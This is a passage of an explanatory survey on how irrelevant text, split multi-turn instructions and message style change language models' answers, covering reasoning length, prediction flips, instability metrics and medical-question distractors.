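The agents described earlier did worse than the models alone with all three kinds of added text. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors carry over from one step to the next, that agents trust their tools' results too readily, and that distracted agents keep calling search tools, which adds more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

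The researchers also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the two were in meaning. From the least similar group to the most similar, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors were weakly associated with shorter outputs. The researchers infer that the models used the extra reasoning to examine text that looked useful.

They call this inverse scaling, meaning that more reasoning leads to worse results, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A confusing distractor could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. The groups probably also contain different types of distractors, since random documents should be concentrated among the least similar pairs and hard distractors among the most similar.

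A smaller analysis compared attention on right and wrong answers, which the margin measurements described earlier did not do. On simple counting questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention could still be a symptom of the model's confusion rather than the cause of its errors.

### Too much reasoning about an easy question

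The counting questions come from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which varied the amount of reasoning directly. A question might state that you have an apple and an orange, then ask how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Between the two sentences, the researchers put one to five distractors, either statements about probability or pieces of Python code. In a version about a cat and a dog, one distractor gives a 46 percent probability that the animals have certain weights.

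With little or no reasoning, the models almost perfectly answered the questions that contained probability statements. The researchers then asked for more reasoning, with phrases such as "think harder" and a larger token budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent on the questions with probability statements and to about 80 percent on those with code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 remained fairly stable on the questions with probability statements and improved on those with code.

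In a second test, the researchers did not control how long the models reasoned. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When the questions contained five probability distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for the shortest answers to 30 percent for the longest.

R1 showed no such decline when asked to reason for longer, which suggests that its longest answers were long because it was already having trouble with the question. Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning whether the length was requested or left to the model, so there is better evidence that extra reasoning harmed it. A model's longer answers can be less accurate even when extra reasoning helps it. On logic puzzles, for example, o3-mini did better when asked to reason more, but its longer answers were less accurate when it chose the length itself.

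The models' written reasoning suggests how the errors arose. It often started with the distractors, turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models tried to use all the information they were given, which works well on school problems in which every number matters but badly on material that includes irrelevant details, such as a tenant's email thread.

Gema and colleagues also tried distractors written in the style of famous paradoxes. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, o3 was more accurate with more of these distractors. They suspect that the familiar style led o3 to treat the question as hard, and that additional distractors made the style less recognisable. If so, a distractor can mislead a model by resembling something in its training data as well as by resembling the evidence.

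Models remained accurate as they reasoned for longer on standard arithmetic tests and on GSM-IC, so the researchers had to design new tasks to produce the harm from longer reasoning. Models also answer the researchers' counting questions almost perfectly without reasoning, so more reasoning could hardly improve the scores.

### Too little checking on a hard problem

*Reasoning Shift* found the opposite change in reasoning length. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of reasoning tokens.

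| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Tokens, alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The paper's text reports the larger losses mentioned earlier, of 9 to 15 percent, but they match a different condition, in which the model had to solve two problems in one reply, so neither problem was irrelevant text. The losses after the Shakespeare text were between 2.5 and 9.8 points, and Gemini's could be due to chance.

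Shorter reasoning didn't always mean worse answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the 74 percent reduction given in the paper's summary when an unrelated question and answer came before graduate-level science questions, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66 percent less reasoning after the Shakespeare extract, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate sample of the mathematics problems, most of the loss was on medium or hard problems.

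Most of the reasoning the model left out would have come after it had found an answer. In a closer study of Qwen3-32B on easier mathematics problems, the Shakespeare extract shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4 percent and the reasoning after it by 36.1 percent. The model was skipping some of its checks. When it mentioned Shakespeare, it briefly dismissed the text as irrelevant and did not use it in its argument.

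To test whether the added text itself suppressed the checks, the researchers took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. They changed only the amount of irrelevant text in front of the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no irrelevant text, and in 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of it. It also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often when the irrelevant text was present. Because the reasoning so far was the same, these differences must come from the added text. The model also reported more confidence in the same partial solutions when the irrelevant text was present.

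The models recovered some of the lost accuracy when the researchers added a sentence to the end of the reasoning telling them to wait and check everything. With Shakespeare still in the context, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent. With Shakespeare removed, it rose to 71.8 percent, close to the 72.7 percent it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, reaching 68.5 percent with Shakespeare and 69.3 percent without it. The irrelevant text therefore seems to make checks both rarer and less effective.

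Shorter reasoning is probably one cause of the errors, but a training experiment indicates that it isn't the only one. Researchers trained Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with added irrelevant text. Afterwards, the model wrote almost as much reasoning with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text as without, but its score still fell from 96.1 percent to 93.8 percent when the text was added.

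### Whether reasoning helps

These results conflict less than they appear to. Hard distractors seem to make models reason for longer, because the text looks worth examining, while unrelated text makes them stop sooner. Lee and colleagues found a weak link between longer distractors and shorter outputs, which is consistent with this. The difficulty of the question matters too. Counting an apple and an orange requires no written steps, so each extra step mostly adds a chance to get distracted. An olympiad problem takes thousands of tokens to solve, and a model that skips its checks will miss some of its mistakes.

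The results also do not contradict the evidence that some reasoning helps. In Hong and colleagues' tests, models answered questions about past conversations better with reasoning turned on. The tenant's question probably falls between the two extremes. A model needs a few steps to compare the dates on the leases and count the days, but a long analysis of the emails about parking would not help.

The content of the steps may matter more than their number. According to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), a method called chain-of-defensive-thought makes models more robust by encouraging them to check their references explicitly. Lee and colleagues' own training method similarly rewards a model for identifying the useful passage.

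### Early guesses in a conversation

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its context. If the tenant asks about notice before she pastes her lease, the model may reply that 30 days is usual. That reply is still in the context when the model reads the 2025 lease.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when information arrives in pieces. This is related to distraction but differs from it because the model needs the later messages to answer correctly. They took 600 instructions for programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, descriptions of tables and summaries of documents, and split them into short pieces.

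In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then would get three hours.

Each of 15 models received every instruction in three forms: whole, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and one piece per message from a simulated user. Ten runs of each produced more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored about 95 percent as well with the list as with the original, which suggests that splitting the instructions lost little information. When the pieces came one at a time, scores were on average 39 percent lower than with the original, even though a model got credit if any answer it gave along the way was right. Scores fell about as much for two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1,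 as for the others.

The researchers measured two parts of this loss. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model solves a task in six of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The models could still do most of the tasks, but not consistently. These changes between runs of the same conversation differ from the prediction flips that Zhang and colleagues studied, which come from adding irrelevant text.

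Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed full answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the others, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The effect appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini even in conversations of only two messages.

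Another test comes close to measuring distraction itself. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a single message, which then contained everything the model needed and made its earlier guesses irrelevant. GPT-4o scored 76.6 percent on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 percent without the repetition and 90.9 percent when it received the list with no conversation before it. The remaining gap of about 14 points suggests that the earlier conversation still lowered its score.

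That gap is also relevant to a dispute about why models fail in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they misunderstand what the user intends, not that they lack the ability to do the task. The good scores with the list support the claim that models have the ability. But misunderstanding an incomplete request can't easily explain why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had stated the request in full.

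### Newer models and rejected suggestions

Laban's team repeated the test with newer models in early 2026. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent. Results improved most on Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. The overall improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with the single-message list, and the older models lost about 36 percent by that measure.

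*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss on 414 of the same tasks. The average score of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 91.7 percent when they received the whole task at once to 55.4 percent when they received it one piece at a time, a relative loss of about 40 percent. The researchers scored only the final reply, which is stricter than crediting any correct answer along the way.

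The results on database queries also suggest a problem with the test. Five of the eight models, from a small Gemma model to Claude Sonnet 5, each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks when the information came in pieces. Models of such different strength would not normally score so alike. Perhaps the way the researchers split or marked the tasks kept the models from solving many of the remaining ones.

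Scores again fell less on programming, from 96 to 93 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98 to 95 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But models program less reliably when users keep changing what they want. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised programs over eight messages, and between 40 and 73 percent of tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier. The models rarely restored it in later messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports losses of up to about 30 percent when users revised their requests.

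Chen and colleagues also had users suggest a change and then reject it. In one example, a shopper buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to keep the original order. The rejected suggestion does not affect the correct total, which is still $300 rather than $150. Such suggestions lowered the average score in conversations from 55.4 to 47.4 percent, and the new errors often contained the rejected detail. Adding two harmless clarifying questions instead lowered the score to 51.0 percent, so about half of the loss may come from the extra messages alone.

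The average score fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent even when the whole task, the suggestion and its rejection were all in one message, so the effect did not depend on a long conversation. For example, a tenant introduces this kind of distractor when she writes to her assistant, "Could I give 30 days? No, ignore that, I'll follow the lease."

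## When the same question gets different answers

Average accuracy measures how many answers are right, but not which ones. Suppose we add irrelevant text to a model's input and change nothing else, and the model then gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right and ten right that it used to get wrong. Its average stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Each of these changes, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is a prediction flip. Most of the experiments described so far compared averages, so they could have missed flips that cancelled out.

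### Measuring the change on each question

A model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so the quantity to compare is its chance of being right. Write s_i0 for that chance when the model sees question i alone, and s_ij for its chance when irrelevant text j comes first. With M different texts, the change on question i is

Δ_i = (s_i1 + s_i2 + ... + s_iM) / M − s_i0

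A negative value means that irrelevant text made a right answer less likely. The average of Δ_i over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy, in which gains and losses can cancel. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues define two measures that prevent this. Instability (INS) averages the size of each change and ignores its direction:

INS = (|Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + ... + |Δ_N|) / N

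Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the questions that irrelevant text hurts most, here the worst 10 percent:

WTD = −(average of the lowest 10 percent of the Δ_i)

Suppose a test has ten questions. Adding irrelevant text doesn't change a model's chance of answering the first eight correctly, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 on the ninth and raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 on the tenth. The average change is 0, while INS is (0.6 + 0.6) / 10, or 0.12. The worst 10 percent is the ninth question, so WTD is 0.6. If the chance had instead fallen by 0.12 on every question, INS would still be 0.12, but the average change would be −0.12 and WTD would be 0.12.

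### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard open-ended questions, and SimpleQA Verified has short factual ones that are also open-ended. The researchers took 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. They made ten irrelevant texts, each with 10,000 tokens of random letter strings such as "grfogdm", and put them in front of the questions.

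Each model answered every question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, twice for each text. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of being right. If that chance is 50 percent in both conditions, two sets of 20 answers will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. INS includes these random differences in the change it measures. They affect WTD even more because it is based on the questions with the largest apparent losses.

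To correct for this, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which the made-up words had no effect, drawing both the "before" and "after" answers at random from those the model had given without the words. The average INS and WTD in these simulations are the noise floors, which they subtracted from the measured values. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5's measured WTD was 28.9 points and its noise floor was 16.8, so more than half of the apparent damage was noise. This table gives the corrected results on GPQA-Diamond, in percentage points except for accuracy.

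| Model | Accuracy alone (percent) | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

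GPT-5.5's average accuracy barely changed on any of the four benchmarks, but its chance of answering correctly fell by 12.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of these questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average and 53.2 on its worst tenth, and it lost about as much on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 8.5 points higher with the made-up words in front, but still lost 21.5 points on its worst tenth.

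The correction probably removes too much. gpt-oss-120b has an INS of 1.2 and an average change of −2.1, but an average of absolute changes can't be smaller than the size of the average change. In the simulations, chance alone decides which questions look worst, whereas in the real data some questions look worst because the made-up words did reduce the model's accuracy on them.

As a check, the researchers selected the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. On average, this method can't overstate the loss, because no other tenth of the questions can have lost more than the true worst tenth. It gave a higher WTD than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including on GPQA-Diamond, where it gave 15.6 for GPT-5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 24.4) and 61.7 for Mistral (40.0 to 74.8). These intervals are wide, and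 the worst tenth of GPQA-Diamond is only 19 questions.

Low accuracy can also make a model look stable. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered 3.8 percent of those questions correctly in the first place, so few correct answers could become wrong.

For one question, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. Without the made-up words, it first chose 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option. With the words in front, it again chose 19, but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Both times it gave an answer before doing the sum, so the result depended on whether it corrected its first guess. For another question, it had to choose which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which is not a vowel, when it saw the question alone, and correctly chose E after the made-up words.

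To see whether such cases were typical, the researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62 percent of the new errors were calculation mistakes, as in the sum above. The model had answered a different question from the one asked, as with the letter Z, in 21 percent of the errors that disappeared but only 6 percent of the new ones. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors, whether new or since corrected, were wrong facts.

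### Why gains and losses can cancel

Meaningless text corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. This may seem odd, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and one right one, so a random disturbance ought to do more harm than good. Researchers had already met the same puzzle in compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that compression often changed accuracy by less than 1 point while 5 percent or more of the answers flipped.

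They explain the balance by the gap between the probabilities a model gives its first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, Llama-2-70B's average gap was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One form of compression changed 5.0 percent of the model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

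If a model first gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 change to the right option, as expected by chance, 18 become right. Accuracy drops by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third change to the right option, which brings the gains and losses closer together.

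A compressed model can gain exactly as many right answers as it loses, leaving its accuracy unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found 145 with identical accuracy. In half of those, the two versions differed on more than 7 percent of questions. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right, though exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in a set that small.

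The effects of irrelevant text might cancel out for the same reason, since it could also change a model's low-confidence answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly, but their results on uncertainty are consistent with it.

### Which questions change

The most degraded questions mostly differ from model to model, at least on these benchmarks, so a developer can't identify the vulnerable questions once and then watch for them in every model. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between their changes on the MMLU-Pro questions was 0.00. Two models' lists of the 50 most degraded questions shared about 8 on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

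Noisy measurements could also produce a low correlation, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They split each model's answers in half and calculated the changes separately for each half. On MMLU-Pro, the two sets of changes had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model has its own fairly stable set of vulnerable questions. Further training can replace that set. In a related test with smaller open models, the changes in the original and assistant versions of one Gemma model had a correlation of only 0.01.

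The researchers then looked for ways to predict the change in GPT-5.4's results. Three other models' judgements of whether a question was ambiguous predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change. GPT-5.4's own uncertainty was more useful. The researchers measured it by how inconsistently the model answered a question on repeated tries without the made-up words, not by asking how confident it was. If the model was right with probability s, its uncertainty was s × (1 − s), which is highest when s is 0.5.

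Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.66 with the squared change, partly because both were calculated from the same answers. Using separate answers for each reduced the correlation to 0.21. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43, so uncertainty does help predict which answers are likely to move, but only modestly. It had almost no relationship with whether they moved towards or away from the right answer.

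### Other kinds of text, and less of it

Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 tokens of random letters because such text contains almost nothing that could be relevant to a question, though few people paste anything like it into an assistant. They also tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA with three other kinds of irrelevant text: random tokens from a model's vocabulary, random webpages, and earlier conversation in which the model had answered 20 unrelated questions.

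Every kind of added text caused flips. The earlier questions produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, perhaps because they looked most like the task. The made-up words had the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so they are not simply an exaggerated version of natural text. Different kinds of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. A test with made-up words can therefore show that a model is unstable, but it poorly predicts which answers a long email thread would change.

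Even ten tokens of made-up words (about three words) had a measurable effect, though that is far too little text to dilute the attention on a question. More text generally had a larger effect, but GPT-5.5's WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000.

Different questions were also affected at different lengths. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. If the tenant deletes most of her emails, she may lower the overall risk of a flip, but an answer that was safe with the full thread could flip with the shorter one.

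### The effect of reasoning

The main results come from models with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, set to its lowest level. This is the study's most important limit, because a small amount of reasoning removed much of the instability. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's INS and WTD both dropped sharply at the low reasoning setting, which added only about 130 tokens per answer. Its accuracy without the made-up words also rose, from 81.2 to 87.9 percent.

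GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but asking it to think step by step before answering had a similar effect. Its WTD fell from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The improvement on SimpleQA was smaller, from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because reasoning through a question does little to help a model recall a fact.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not lower WTD for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 had mostly stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule. These results don't conflict with the inverse scaling described earlier, which appeared on very easy counting questions.

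The made-up words shortened some models' reasoning, as Shakespeare's plays did in *Reasoning Shift*. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens without the words and 1,631 with them, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 wrote slightly more reasoning with the words.

### How training changes stability

Training that makes a model more accurate can also make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues tracked Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using copies its developers released from many stages of training. They found that INS and WTD rose as the model learned to answer questions. Both rose further when the developers trained it on example conversations, which barely changed its accuracy, and again when they trained it to prefer better replies.

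Two other small models showed the same pattern. WTD rose from 13.7 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 21.3 in the assistant version, and from 24.5 to 40.7 in Gemma 4 12B. The researchers tested these models differently, using 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and measuring the probability each model assigned to the correct option rather than collecting repeated answers. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will show a larger change whenever that option changes. Some of the increase may therefore occur because the assistant versions concentrate their probability more, and the study does not isolate this effect.

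The training material may also matter. Three copies of Olmo-3 started from the same point and were then trained on different mixtures of text. The copy trained on question-and-answer material had an INS of 6.5, and the one trained on mathematics and code had 5.2. The copy trained on the developers' final mixture had the highest INS, 6.9, and the best accuracy. Only one copy was trained on each mixture, so this evidence is only suggestive.

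### Randomness and wording

People who ask a chat assistant the same thing twice often get two different replies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this as a matter of outcome consistency, meaning whether a system consistently succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right, one of two attempts will be right and the other wrong about 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the question and context are the same. Irrelevant text causes a different problem because it changes the model's chance of being right.

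Asking a question once with irrelevant text and once without it can't show whether the text changed the answer or the answer varied by chance. On the ninth question in the worked case, the model would answer correctly without the text and incorrectly with it in 63 percent of such pairs (0.9 × 0.7). If the text had no effect and the chance of a correct answer stayed at 0.9, the same result would still occur in 9 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.1). The researchers therefore needed 20 answers in each condition.

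Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token, but the output may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits, and servers may use a different order when they handle more requests at once. In 2025, the company sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

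These rounding differences matter most when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Thinking Machines eliminated the differences by fixing the order of the additions, which slowed the model somewhat, and then got 1,000 identical replies. Making replies repeatable would not stop irrelevant text from changing an answer. If the tenant's emails make "30" more probable than "60", a repeatable system will give her the wrong notice period every time she asks.

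Wording is a third reason for answers to vary, and the size of its effect is disputed. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring software that fails to recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. The researchers tried 12 versions of the instructions on each of six benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, had a standard deviation across the versions of 28 points with rigid scoring and half a point when another language model graded the answers.

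However, Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers, and found that here too, results on individual questions can change while the average stays steady. On the same science questions, Gemma 2 was either right under all 12 versions or wrong under all 12 for only 86 percent of the sample. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73 percent, and on GPQA-Diamond it was 52 percent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that 15 to 30 percent of questions received at least two different answers when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

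Paraphrasing a question can slightly alter its meaning, which makes some of these changes hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every question and instruction unchanged. They also used a language model to identify the final answer in each reply, so rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the answer flips they found.

### What a flip means for someone who asks once

The tenant will probably ask about her notice period only once. If her question is like the ninth one in the worked case, pasting the emails raises her risk of a wrong answer from 10 to 70 percent. She won't notice, because she never sees the answer she would have received without them. The average change is zero only because the emails improve the answers to the tenth question. That question may come from a tenant in another building, so the improvement wouldn't spare her the extra month's rent a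 wrong answer could cost her.

Such flips arguably matter less to someone who asks hundreds of questions of similar importance. Nobody knows in advance whether their question is vulnerable, so a person's overall chance of a right answer is the same with or without the irrelevant text. Over many questions, they will gain on some and lose on others, and may end up no worse off. This reasoning doesn't hold when one question matters far more than the rest, as the tenant's does.

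It also assumes that the losses fall on people at random. Since each model's changes are largely repeatable, the same questions tend to get worse answers each time, and the people who ask them would be affected each time too. If those questions happened to include ones about joint tenancies, people who share flats would get worse answers while the average looked fine. No one has shown that this happens. Zhang and colleagues studied benchmark questions, not the people who might ask them.

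INS can miss part of the risk to an individual because it averages over the ten irrelevant texts before taking the size of the change. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering a question correctly, and five texts raise this to 1.0 while the other five lower it to 0.2. Δ_i is then 0, so the question counts as perfectly stable. But the tenant has pasted only one thread, so her chance is either 1.0 or 0.2. A neighbour with the same lease but different emails could get a different answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust.

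Answer changes that cancel out on average can also hurt a single user when an agent has to get several steps right. If two independent steps each have a 60 percent chance of success, the agent completes both 36 percent of the time. If irrelevant text raises one chance to 90 percent and lowers the other to 30 percent, the average is still 60 percent, but the agent completes both steps only 27 percent of the time.

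## What people actually give to models

People give models patient notes, financial statements and long messages in their own words. These inputs rarely include 10,000 tokens of made-up words, or a neighbour's shampoo in a question about the price of soap, but they do contain irrelevant material for ordinary reasons. Medical records, for example, often contain template wording and passages copied forward from older notes. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) notes that a doctor may disregard such text by instinct, but it could confuse a model.

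Natural noise of this kind is hard to study because researchers rarely have a clean version of the same record for comparison. Most therefore add noise to clean text or alter real messages. This lets them measure the noise's effect, but artificial noise may be easier or harder to ignore than natural noise.

### Clinical words in the wrong place

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added all the noise themselves. They took a medical term from a wrong answer to each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence that used the term without saying anything about the patient's health. In one version, called MedDistractQA, the sentence used the term in another sense, for example by saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the other version,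 it applied the term to someone else, such as a relative or a pet.

One question asks what kind of virus best explains why a six-year-old boy has had pain when urinating for two days and has red, cloudy urine. The correct answer is a double-stranded DNA virus, which fits adenovirus. In the added sentence, the boy jokes that the plot of his favourite mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o's response called the joke a hint and chose the single-stranded DNA virus, even though it noted that the virus it considered does not typically cause urinary infections.

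That reply shows a weakness in the test as well as in the model. Exam writers normally choose every detail for a reason, so an odd remark about DNA in an exam question probably would be a hint. The same model might treat the joke differently in notes from a real consultation.

Across 29 models, adding the wordplay lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and adding the remarks about other people lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9 points. Open general-purpose models lost nearly 11 points on average, while proprietary models lost less than 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less, so the largest drop is a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform.

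Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect, whereas the same advice had raised accuracy by about five points on GSM-IC. Extra training on medical text did not reliably help either, though the comparison included only three open medical models. The researchers also tried retrieval, adding the best-matching paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Its effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9, and most models did worse, so even a good textbook can supply hard distractors. This test is closer to a real product because a search tool picked the paragraph from genuine medical writing.

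*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* reports a similar result for neurosurgery exam questions. Every model lost accuracy when the researchers added clinical-sounding text with no useful information, and the loss was disproportionately large on neuropathology questions.

In a real consultation, remarks about other people's health are sometimes relevant. An aunt's early heart attack may belong in the patient's family history, whereas a friend's low blood sugar is a distractor. A system that deleted everything about third parties would remove some evidence along with the distractors.

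### The way patients write

Patients' messages also vary in tone, spelling and layout. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change the advice models give. They used 147 health questions posted on Reddit and 61 patient questions attached to GPT-4-written summaries of cancer cases. They left out conditions tied to one sex.

The Reddit posts were real, but the researchers made the changes to them. Simple software added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole message in lowercase or capitals. Llama-3-8B rewrote the message in an uncertain or colourful tone, or swapped or removed the patient's gender.

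Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, then advised each patient. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get something such as a lab test. To allow for chance variation between runs, they subtracted the rate at which the advice changed on unaltered messages. This table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above that rate. "Less care" means the model switched to telling the patient to manage at home, and the last column counts cases in which clinicians disagreed.

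| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care | Less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

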